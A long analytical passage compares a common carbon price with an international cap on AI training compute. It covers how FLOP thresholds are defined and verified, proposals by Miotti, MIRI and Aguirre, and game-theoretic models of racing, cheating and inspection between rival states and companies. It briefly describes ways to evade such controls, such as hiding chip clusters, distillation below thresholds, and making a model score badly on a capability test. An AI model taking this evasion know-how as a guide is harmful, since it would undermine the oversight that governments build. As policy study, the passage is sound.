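That difference in timing helps to explain why the United States stopped the shipping plan but got only an exemption from the minimum tax. When it threatened the tax's supporters, dozens of countries already had the tax in their laws and expected revenue from it. The shipping plan had not yet become law or raised revenue, and its opponents only needed to delay it. A group that wants to start without the largest economy probably has to put its rule into force before that economy organizes against it, or be strong enough to resist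 sanctions.

However, Canada ended its consumer charge even though it was already in force. Voters saw the charge every time they bought petrol, and the government could end it without asking anyone else. If Canada had charged it under an agreement with other countries, ending it would at least have meant breaking a promise to them. Cramton and colleagues also expect voters to accept a carbon price more readily when their competitors pay it too. No country has yet tested this, because no government in these cases raised its carbon price on condition that other countries raised theirs.

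Exemptions did damage in different ways. In Canada, equal treatment meant that a concession to Alberta lowered the minimum for every province. In the tax agreement, the concession to American groups created a second system and left the 15% minimum in place for everyone else. Requiring equal treatment keeps the minimum the same for all members, but it gives the most reluctant member more influence over its level. Without that requirement, the other members can keep a higher minimum, though their companies must compete with those that pay less.

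## Whether a compute cap can be defined and checked as one number for all

Governments had measured fuel use and company profits for decades before they tried to agree on shared rates for either. AI has no measure as well established. The best candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10²⁴.

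To serve as a common commitment, a compute cap would need the qualities that made a carbon price a good candidate: a single number, similar effort from everyone, compliance that others can check, and some freedom in how to comply.

### Counting the operations

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed it short pieces of text called tokens and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

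training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can also estimate the total from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so 10,000 of them could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ in that time, although chips rarely reach full speed.

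*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators use training compute as a measure. Companies plan expensive runs carefully, so they can state the compute before training begins, whereas a test for dangerous abilities needs an existing model. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. A developer that trains with less compute to avoid a rule usually ends up with a weaker model. Small developers can mostly ignore such rules because large runs are expensive. At 2024 rental prices, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million.

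The hardware also has practical advantages, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Outsiders can detect large computing facilities and count the chips, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

### A speed limit, a quota or a tax

A cap on each training run would set the same limit for every country, but it wouldn't limit the number of runs. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, one country could carry out a thousand runs just below it while another carried out none, and both would comply.

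A national allotment would work like an emissions quota, by limiting the total compute each country could use. Countries would have to agree on their shares, and they would have the same arguments they had at Kyoto. The United States would presumably want shares based on existing data centers, and India shares based on population. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 partly resembled such allotments, because it limited how many advanced American chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

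A tax on compute would be the closest equivalent to a carbon price. All countries could charge the same amount per FLOP and keep their own revenue. But a carbon price works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so it doesn't matter who makes the cuts. If the main danger from AI is a single very capable model, one large run may be dangerous even when a thousand small runs with the same total compute are harmless. A 100% tax on a $70 million run might stop a university, but not a company that expected to earn billions from the model.

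A per-run cap suits this kind of danger better than a tax does, even though it limits a quantity. It also avoids the main problem with emissions limits, because countries have no fixed total to divide. But it would not require equal effort from everyone, since a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would halt the largest projects of American and Chinese companies and change nothing in a country where nobody trains large models.

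### Proposals for a ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023, with Akash Wasil) proposes a ban on civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow safety rules, which might include outside audits. Countries would review both thresholds at least once a year.

A related policy paper would have let one international consortium train larger models, but Miotti's treaty has no such exemption. A comment on the forum post *international treaty for global compute caps* calls the exemption a very bad idea because nobody knows how to build such models safely, whoever runs the project.

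The best-developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also puts the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while anyone could carry out smaller ones freely. Existing models would stay legal, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still gave the same three numbers in May 2026.

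Countries could keep these limits in the ratio 100:10:1 and negotiate only one number, much as they could with the IMF staff's three carbon prices. Exemptions are harder to reduce to a number. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

The rule for existing models would also treat developers unequally. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that had trained one with 10²⁶ could keep using it and add another 10²³ FLOP, while a newcomer would have to stop at 10²⁴. Kyoto's base year had a similar effect, since it gave the largest allowances to the countries that had been emitting the most. Anyone can download many of the existing models, which reduces the established companies' advantage but does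 not remove it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) combines a limit on the total compute that goes into a model with a limit on how fast the finished system may compute. His total includes the compute used to prepare the training data and, if another AI model produced that data, the compute that went into that model. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a model on text written by another model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to make. An ordinary count gives 10²⁴ FLOP, and Aguirre's gives slightly more than 10²⁶. His count is harder to evade, but inspectors would have to trace where all the training data came from.

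The proposals define a FLOP differently. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, but developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Read literally, his treaty would not count those operations. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. Countries could settle such details once. They would also need a rule for adding up successive training runs, since a developer could otherwise train a model to just below the cap, stop, and continue training it in a new run.

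### What existing laws require

Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but they do not forbid larger runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". As Heim and Koessler explain, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The developer can also try to show that the model does not pose this risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

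A mistake does much less harm under these laws than it would under a cap. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A cap would stop everyone from building a harmless model that exceeded it. The paper also argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risks well.

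Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an "initial filter" for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely. They think regulators should use crude measures to trigger mild duties and more precise measures to decide on strict ones. A cap attaches the strictest possible rule to a crude measure. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. If one model could cause a catastrophe, waiting until after training to test it may be too dangerous. That justifies a cap for the gravest risks, but not for ordinary ones such as biased hiring software.

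A fixed cap would also block more projects over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The EU's law would supervise the models above its threshold, but a cap at the same level would require countries to give them up.

### More capability from the same compute

The AI researcher Sara Hooker objects to fixed thresholds even as triggers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, rises as their methods improve.

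Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer under a fixed cap could build what would take 27 times as much compute today. Ho and his colleagues found that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, but their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly five to 14 months, so efficiency could be growing by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

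The table shows how this would affect a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP over three years, and also includes a slightly faster rate of six times a year. Its last column uses 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. These chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Cap that would hold capability constant | Time 16 chips need to reach that cap |
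|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 months |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 5.3 times | 150 times | 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 days |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |

Countries would have to keep lowering both the cap and the size of the clusters they monitored. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. Chips are also getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler report that a dollar buys twice as much compute about every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly rise in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a $70 million model to about $1 million in three years.

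A carbon price does not have this problem, because a ton of carbon dioxide does not become 27 times as harmful in three years. Countries could keep the same carbon price for about five years at a time, but they would need to change a compute cap at least every year. The technical body MIRI proposes could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

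Countries could instead agree in advance to divide the cap by three every year, which would leave them only the starting level to negotiate. But if efficiency rose sixfold each year, developers at the cap would have the equivalent of eight times as much compute after three years. If it rose only 1.8 times a year, the cap would by then be more than four times as strict as necessary. Countries would also need to decide when to relax the cap. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should lead them to do so.

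Another option is to measure "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. If those methods were 27 times as efficient as today's, each operation would count 27 times. The limit would keep its meaning as methods improved, but inspectors would have to assess methods that companies keep secret. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

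Scher and colleagues would try to stop the improvement itself by restricting research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This might be feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the commitment would no longer be one number, and governments would have to agree on what researchers may study.

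Research can also advance suddenly. Ho and his co-authors estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If developers made a similar discovery in secret, an annual review would come too late.

### Compute after the main training run

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further on particular tasks. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. The EU's law also counts later training and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

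This difference matters more now than it did in 2024. The research institute Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training instead. A cap set between the two models' compute levels would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model. But Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so this one case does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

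Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this can produce similar capabilities with much less compute, possibly below a legal threshold.

A model can also become more capable without further training if it uses more compute on each question. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that this threatens the whole approach of setting a threshold on training compute, because a model trained below the threshold could match one trained above it. However, an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute per question.

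Adding inference compute to the training total would not work well. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model generates a million tokens before answering, it uses 1,000 times as much, which is still a tiny fraction of a 10²⁴ cap. Five billion ordinary answers, however, would use up the whole cap. A popular chatbot would therefore break the rule, while a small group could run the same model at much greater length without coming near the cap. Ord objects more generally that such a threshold would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

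Aguirre's limit on how fast a finished system can compute would handle this case better, because it applies while the system is running and doesn't depend on how many people have used it before. But inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary use as well as training.

Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually, and still wanted regulators to update their thresholds. The newer models support Hooker's criticism of fixed numbers. They weaken the case for a ceiling based on compute alone more than the case for compute as a first filter, since regulators can add other tests to a filter.

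### Finding the chips

Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to a declared site. They would register the type, number and location of the chips and update the register every 90 days. They would also announce any transfer two weeks ahead and destroy old chips only under supervision.

Some owners would try to hide their chips. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster, and how long that cluster would take to break a cap. The times assume the chips run at half their maximum speed for 8-bit numbers.

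| Number of H100 chips | Difficulty of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite hard | 4 months | 32 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks, and governments might not find it. A cap of 10²⁶ would be much easier to check, because a cluster that could break it within a few months is probably too large to hide. But this advantage would be temporary. If efficiency triples each year, a 10²⁴ run could match the capabilities of a 10²⁶ model after a little more than four years. The higher cap would also allow far more capable models from the start.

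Climate inspections can tolerate small errors, because if a country hides 1% of its emissions, the hidden part causes only about 1% of the damage from its total. But a single hidden AI training run might defeat the purpose of a compute cap, so countries would need much more reliable checks for compute than for carbon.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Checking a compute cap takes more than knowing where the chips are, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run old ones. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. This is even harder with training methods in which a model produces many answers and then learns from the best ones, because much of that process looks like ordinary use.

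MIRI's draft relies at first on inspectors who visit sites and see the training code and data. Companies and governments would worry about exposing their secrets, even though the inspectors could not take any data away. A cap without restrictions on methods would require less access, since the owner of the chips could report how much compute a customer used.

Equipment built into the chips might eventually replace many of these visits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government. Less secure versions might take months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then, so they still expected two to five years. They thought engineers might be able to add the equipment to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

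The AI Futures Project, an American research group, has suggested starting with the companies' own records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research would need such records, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody was checking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a system in which each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

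On a separate website that supplements the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% to improve its models might be using 21%. People could also dispute how the jobs are sorted, much as a government could describe a secret carbon-tax refund as some other tax cut. Countries could start registering large data centers with existing methods, but they have no proven way to check everything the chips do.

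### Limiting a share of compute or testing the model

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. The letter did not specify a method. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

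Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's compute that can be spent on making models more capable, perhaps to 15%. The limit would cover experiments and data generation as well as the final training run, so it would also slow the rise in algorithmic efficiency. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

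However, an equal share would not give companies equal capacity. At 15%, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 to improve its models, while one with 100,000 could use only 15,000. A company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. The limit is a single number, but like those of an equal percentage cut in emissions, its effects depend heavily on where each party starts.

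A large cut in compute may also slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company reduces the share of its compute that it uses for capabilities from 64% to about 20%. If efficiency kept rising threefold each year, about one year of progress would make up for the loss. Efficiency would probably rise more slowly with fewer experiments, but Larsen and Dean still think the delay is too short to solve the problem by itself.

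OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the measure he has in mind is perplexity. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a set value.

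Such a limit would not become looser as training methods improved, because a more efficient method would bring a model to the same perplexity sooner. But developers can only estimate a model's perplexity before they train it, so they would have to test the model during training and stop before it crossed the limit. They would all need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. A company could make its model perform badly on the test while keeping its other abilities. The test would also miss much of what a model gains by working longer on each question. Pachocki wants other measurements as well, and he did not say where the first limit should be.

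## Whether a common compute cap would make restraint pay for rival states

Even if countries could define and check a compute cap, they would still need a reason to accept it. A common carbon price gives each country one, because a higher price also makes all the others cut more. Nobody appears to have published work applying this argument to AI, so the comparison that follows is untested. The closest existing work, economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), compares one AI company slowing down by itself with a common rule that slows all of them.

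### Two countries that slow down

Suppose two rival countries can each slow their AI development by some number of units. Each unit costs the country that slows down c, mostly in lost products and profits. It also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth a to each of the two countries. For every unit by which one country slows more than the other, it loses a further v by falling behind, and its rival gains v. Country 1 then ends with

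a(r₁ + r₂) − c × r₁ − v(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the units by which the two countries slow down.

A country that slows down alone gains a − c − v per unit of restraint, which is usually a loss. If both countries must slow down equally, each gains 2a − c per unit, without the v term because neither falls behind. The table shows the results for one unit of restraint when c is 1 and v is 0.5.

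| Value of a unit of restraint to each country (a) | It slows down alone | Both slow down | Only its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the middle row, a common commitment works as it does for carbon. Neither country would slow down alone, but both gain if they slow down together. In the bottom row, each country values safety enough that it would slow down alone if it did not fear falling behind, so rivalry makes a common commitment more useful.

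In the top row, the countries lose even if they slow down together. When c is 1, two countries gain from slowing down together only if a is above 0.5, while ten would gain if a were above 0.1. In the ten-player game, a player who gave a dollar along with everyone else got $2 back. With two players and the same return per dollar, he would get 40 cents. A country that makes a deal with one rival gets only that rival's restraint in exchange for its own, so for the deal to be worthwhile, it has to take the danger more seriously than it would in a larger group.

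Two countries also have less need for a single number, because they could negotiate two different limits much more easily than 190 countries could negotiate 190. In the Munich experiment, a uniform commitment did no better than a negotiated list when the players were identical. The two countries do need each limit to depend on the other.

A common cap makes it safer to sign an agreement, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to break one. Although v disappears when both countries slow down, a country that cheats still gains it. In the middle row, a country that secretly carries on while its rival slows down gets 1.2 instead of 0.4. Without the rivalry it would get 0.7, so v raises the gain from cheating from 0.3 to 0.8.

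### How racing companies respond to a common rule

In Gan's model, three identical AI companies each decide what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate the programming of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, that if each company spends half its compute this way, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

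Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan adds up the monthly risks over the whole race to measure the total danger, and asks how much an extra month must reduce it to be worth the wait. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A company that sets its own pace needs a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly cost of waiting. The prize for winning, as a share of everything the companies have at stake, is π, and κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's chance of winning it.

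With Gan's numbers, this comes to 3 × 0.25 + 0.075 × 2 × 50, or 8.25 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Ordinary free-riding raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5 points come from the prize for finishing first, which plays the same part as v. Those points disappear under a common rule because the companies' chances of winning stay the same.

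| Who slows down | Share of compute spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The model is more useful for understanding why a common rule would help than for predicting how much. Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend half their compute on racing, which partly accounts for the large effect of the prize. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The best unlimited rule would make the race last almost six years, and Gan assumes that all three companies obey it.

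UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar incentive among companies. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda argue that a company may race because the others do, since a catastrophe would hurt it even if it held back. They think this could explain why companies that warn about AI also invest billions in it, and why some of them call for regulation. Common constraints would let them be more careful without falling behind.

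*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Their choices depended on their opponents' actions, their fear of falling behind and their attitudes to risk. But each player's risk affected only that player, so one player's caution did not protect the other. The experiment supports including v in the model but provides no evidence about a.

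### When the most advanced system creates the danger

In the two-country model, a unit of restraint is equally useful whichever country provides it. But the danger from AI may depend mostly on the most advanced system anywhere, so if one country slows down and the other doesn't, the world may be no safer.

The results change if restraint helps only when both countries slow down. With c at 1 and v at 0.5 again, a country that slows down alone now gets −1.5, and its racing rival gets 0.5. If a is 0.7, each country gets 0.4 when both slow down, so each would still do slightly better by racing. If a is 0.9, each gets 0.8 when both slow down, and a country that races instead loses 0.3 because it brings back the danger.

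Each country then wants to slow down as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Both countries may still race, because neither wants to slow down alone. A common commitment would help by assuring each that the other will do its part. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change*, by act65, also suggests that the race could become a stag hunt. A country that expects to lose control of what it builds has little to gain by finishing first.

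In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. The companies always race if the risk is low, and slow down without any agreement if it is high. At intermediate risk they could do either, so an agreement is likely to make the most difference there.

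For example, a company's own progress at full speed might raise its profits by 30% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 20%. If both race, each company's profits grow by 10% a year. If safety research can keep up with half that speed and both slow down to match, profits grow by 5%. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. A company that slowed down alone would lose 15 percentage points of growth and still face the risk from its rival.

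In this kind of race, if one of two AI powers secretly exceeds a cap, the other's restraint may achieve nothing. A third country with enough chips could also undermine that restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that it is harder to keep companies from racing when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### The leader gives up more than the follower

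A common compute cap could slow one country more than the other, because it restricts only developers who would otherwise exceed it. If American developers were about to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and Chinese developers one with 10²⁶, a cap of 10²⁶ would cut the American run to a tenth of its planned compute and leave the Chinese run unchanged. For the United States, this would be much like slowing down alone.

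In the original two-country model, with a at 0.7, if the leader slows down by one unit and the follower by k units, the leader's payoff is −0.8 + 1.2k, so it gains only if k is more than two-thirds. The follower's payoff is 1.2 − 0.8k, which falls as k rises, so it would prefer a cap that doesn't slow it down. A carbon price is more even because every country has to start charging it, including those with low emissions.

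The countries could instead freeze their AI development where it is, but the country behind would then give up its chance to catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, China has good reason to refuse a freeze, and the United States has good reason to refuse an equal cap.

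A cap that let the follower catch up with the leader could also make a later race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of such a race in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much worse it is to lose.

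If the leader chooses safety level s and is ahead by Δ, the follower can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It will do so if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, its expected payoff if it lets the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep s at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and nothing for the loser (e = 1), s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With no lead, s is zero and disaster is certain. If an agreement brought two countries level and then collapsed, they would start the most dangerous race possible in this model.

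### How long a freeze could last

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a freeze between two countries. The follower is six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors would therefore have less time to catch it the longer the pause lasted.

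Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that is caught returns to the race and gets 1. To make cheating unattractive, inspectors need to catch at least 32% of attempts in time. At that rate, a cheater averages 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 points, the same as for keeping the agreement.

As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, achieving that 32% requires more intensive inspections. Neither country will pay more for them than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, and their cost reaches that limit after about 19 months. The agreement can last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't start if they cost twice as much. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese agreement, includes a five-year pause.

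The agreement is even harder to sustain between equals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the countries would not sign at Gan's original inspection cost.

Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The example is more useful for showing that a freeze on capabilities becomes harder to enforce while the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the agreement would last only about 11 months. This supports limiting the total number of chips as well as the size of training runs, although countries would then have to divide up a fixed quantity again.

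### Countries that doubt the danger

The value of restraint depends on what each government believes about AI. AI experts disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe at all, which is a more basic disagreement than the one among economists over how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does. Gan's first paper cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, far below the 75% in its main scenario.

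The risk of catastrophe strongly affects whether an agreement can work. When Gan uses the risks from the 75% scenario in the two-country model, a pause can be enforced only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would keep pausing even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart its program doesn't deter it. If the catastrophe risk in an unrestrained race is 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it can't last even a week at the original inspection cost. Halving that cost lets it last about five months.

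Two governments that disagree about the danger would also propose different caps. Under the lowest-pledge rule, the more permissive cap would apply. If one country proposed 10²⁵ FLOP and the other proposed 10²⁸, the cap would be 10²⁸, which might not restrain anyone for years. Cramton and colleagues would start their agreement without countries that want too weak a commitment, but an agreement between two rivals can't leave one of them out.

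The more worried country could pay the other to slow down. If a is 0.9 for the first country and 0.3 for the second, then for each unit that both slow down, the first gains 0.8 and the second loses 0.4. A payment of 0.5 per unit would leave both better off. But a government that wanted to be paid would have a reason to understate its worry, just as countries that receive climate payments have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

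### Alternatives to a fixed cap

A cap that falls every year would eventually restrain the follower too. If the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower with 10²⁵, a cap that starts at 10²⁶ and falls by a factor of three each year would reach the follower's level after about two years. Until then, only the leader would give anything up. If training methods also improved threefold each year, the follower would have caught up with the leader by the time the cap affected it.

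An agreement on pace would treat the two countries more equally. Each could promise to reach every new level of capability a year later than planned, so a country with a six-month lead would keep it. This comes closest to the model in which v disappears. But inspectors would have to know how fast each country would have moved without the agreement. Countries could exaggerate how fast they had planned to move, much as some countries pledge to cut emissions from a level they might never have reached. Limiting the share of compute spent on new capabilities would be easier to check, but would favour the country with more chips.

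The leader could also offer other countries some of the benefits of AI in return for restraint. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, if the losing team received 60% of what the winner got, e would fall from 1 to 0.4. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 could then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. A windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share extremely large profits, is meant to work this way. Governments might offer one another access to AI services or medical discoveries. In the two-country model, when a is 0.7, sharing that reduced v from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the reward for cheating from 0.8 to 0.5. But the winner might no longer need the loser's cooperation by the time it had to share the benefits.

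Countries could go further and share their research. Gan's first paper finds that if every company immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. If two rival countries did this, the leader would give away its lead. President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its lead with China, according to VOA.

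Sharing safety research might be easier. In Gan's two-country example, if the follower does as much safety research as the leader during the pause, the agreement lasts until about month 25 instead of month 19. Cooperation is then less risky, so both countries are willing to pay more for inspections. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes cooperation on safety research much harder and encourages secrecy, so governments may need to begin cooperating before the race gets much closer.

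### What governments and companies have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit AI development. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they met again in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they scheduled the next round of talks for November.

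It is unclear whether that formal session took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in a speech that month, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to warn each other quickly about serious incidents and to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, said that before exchanging such warnings, both governments would need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

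The two leaders met for a third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This resembles a common commitment, because the same rule applies to both countries and neither falls behind if both obey it. But it contains no number, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

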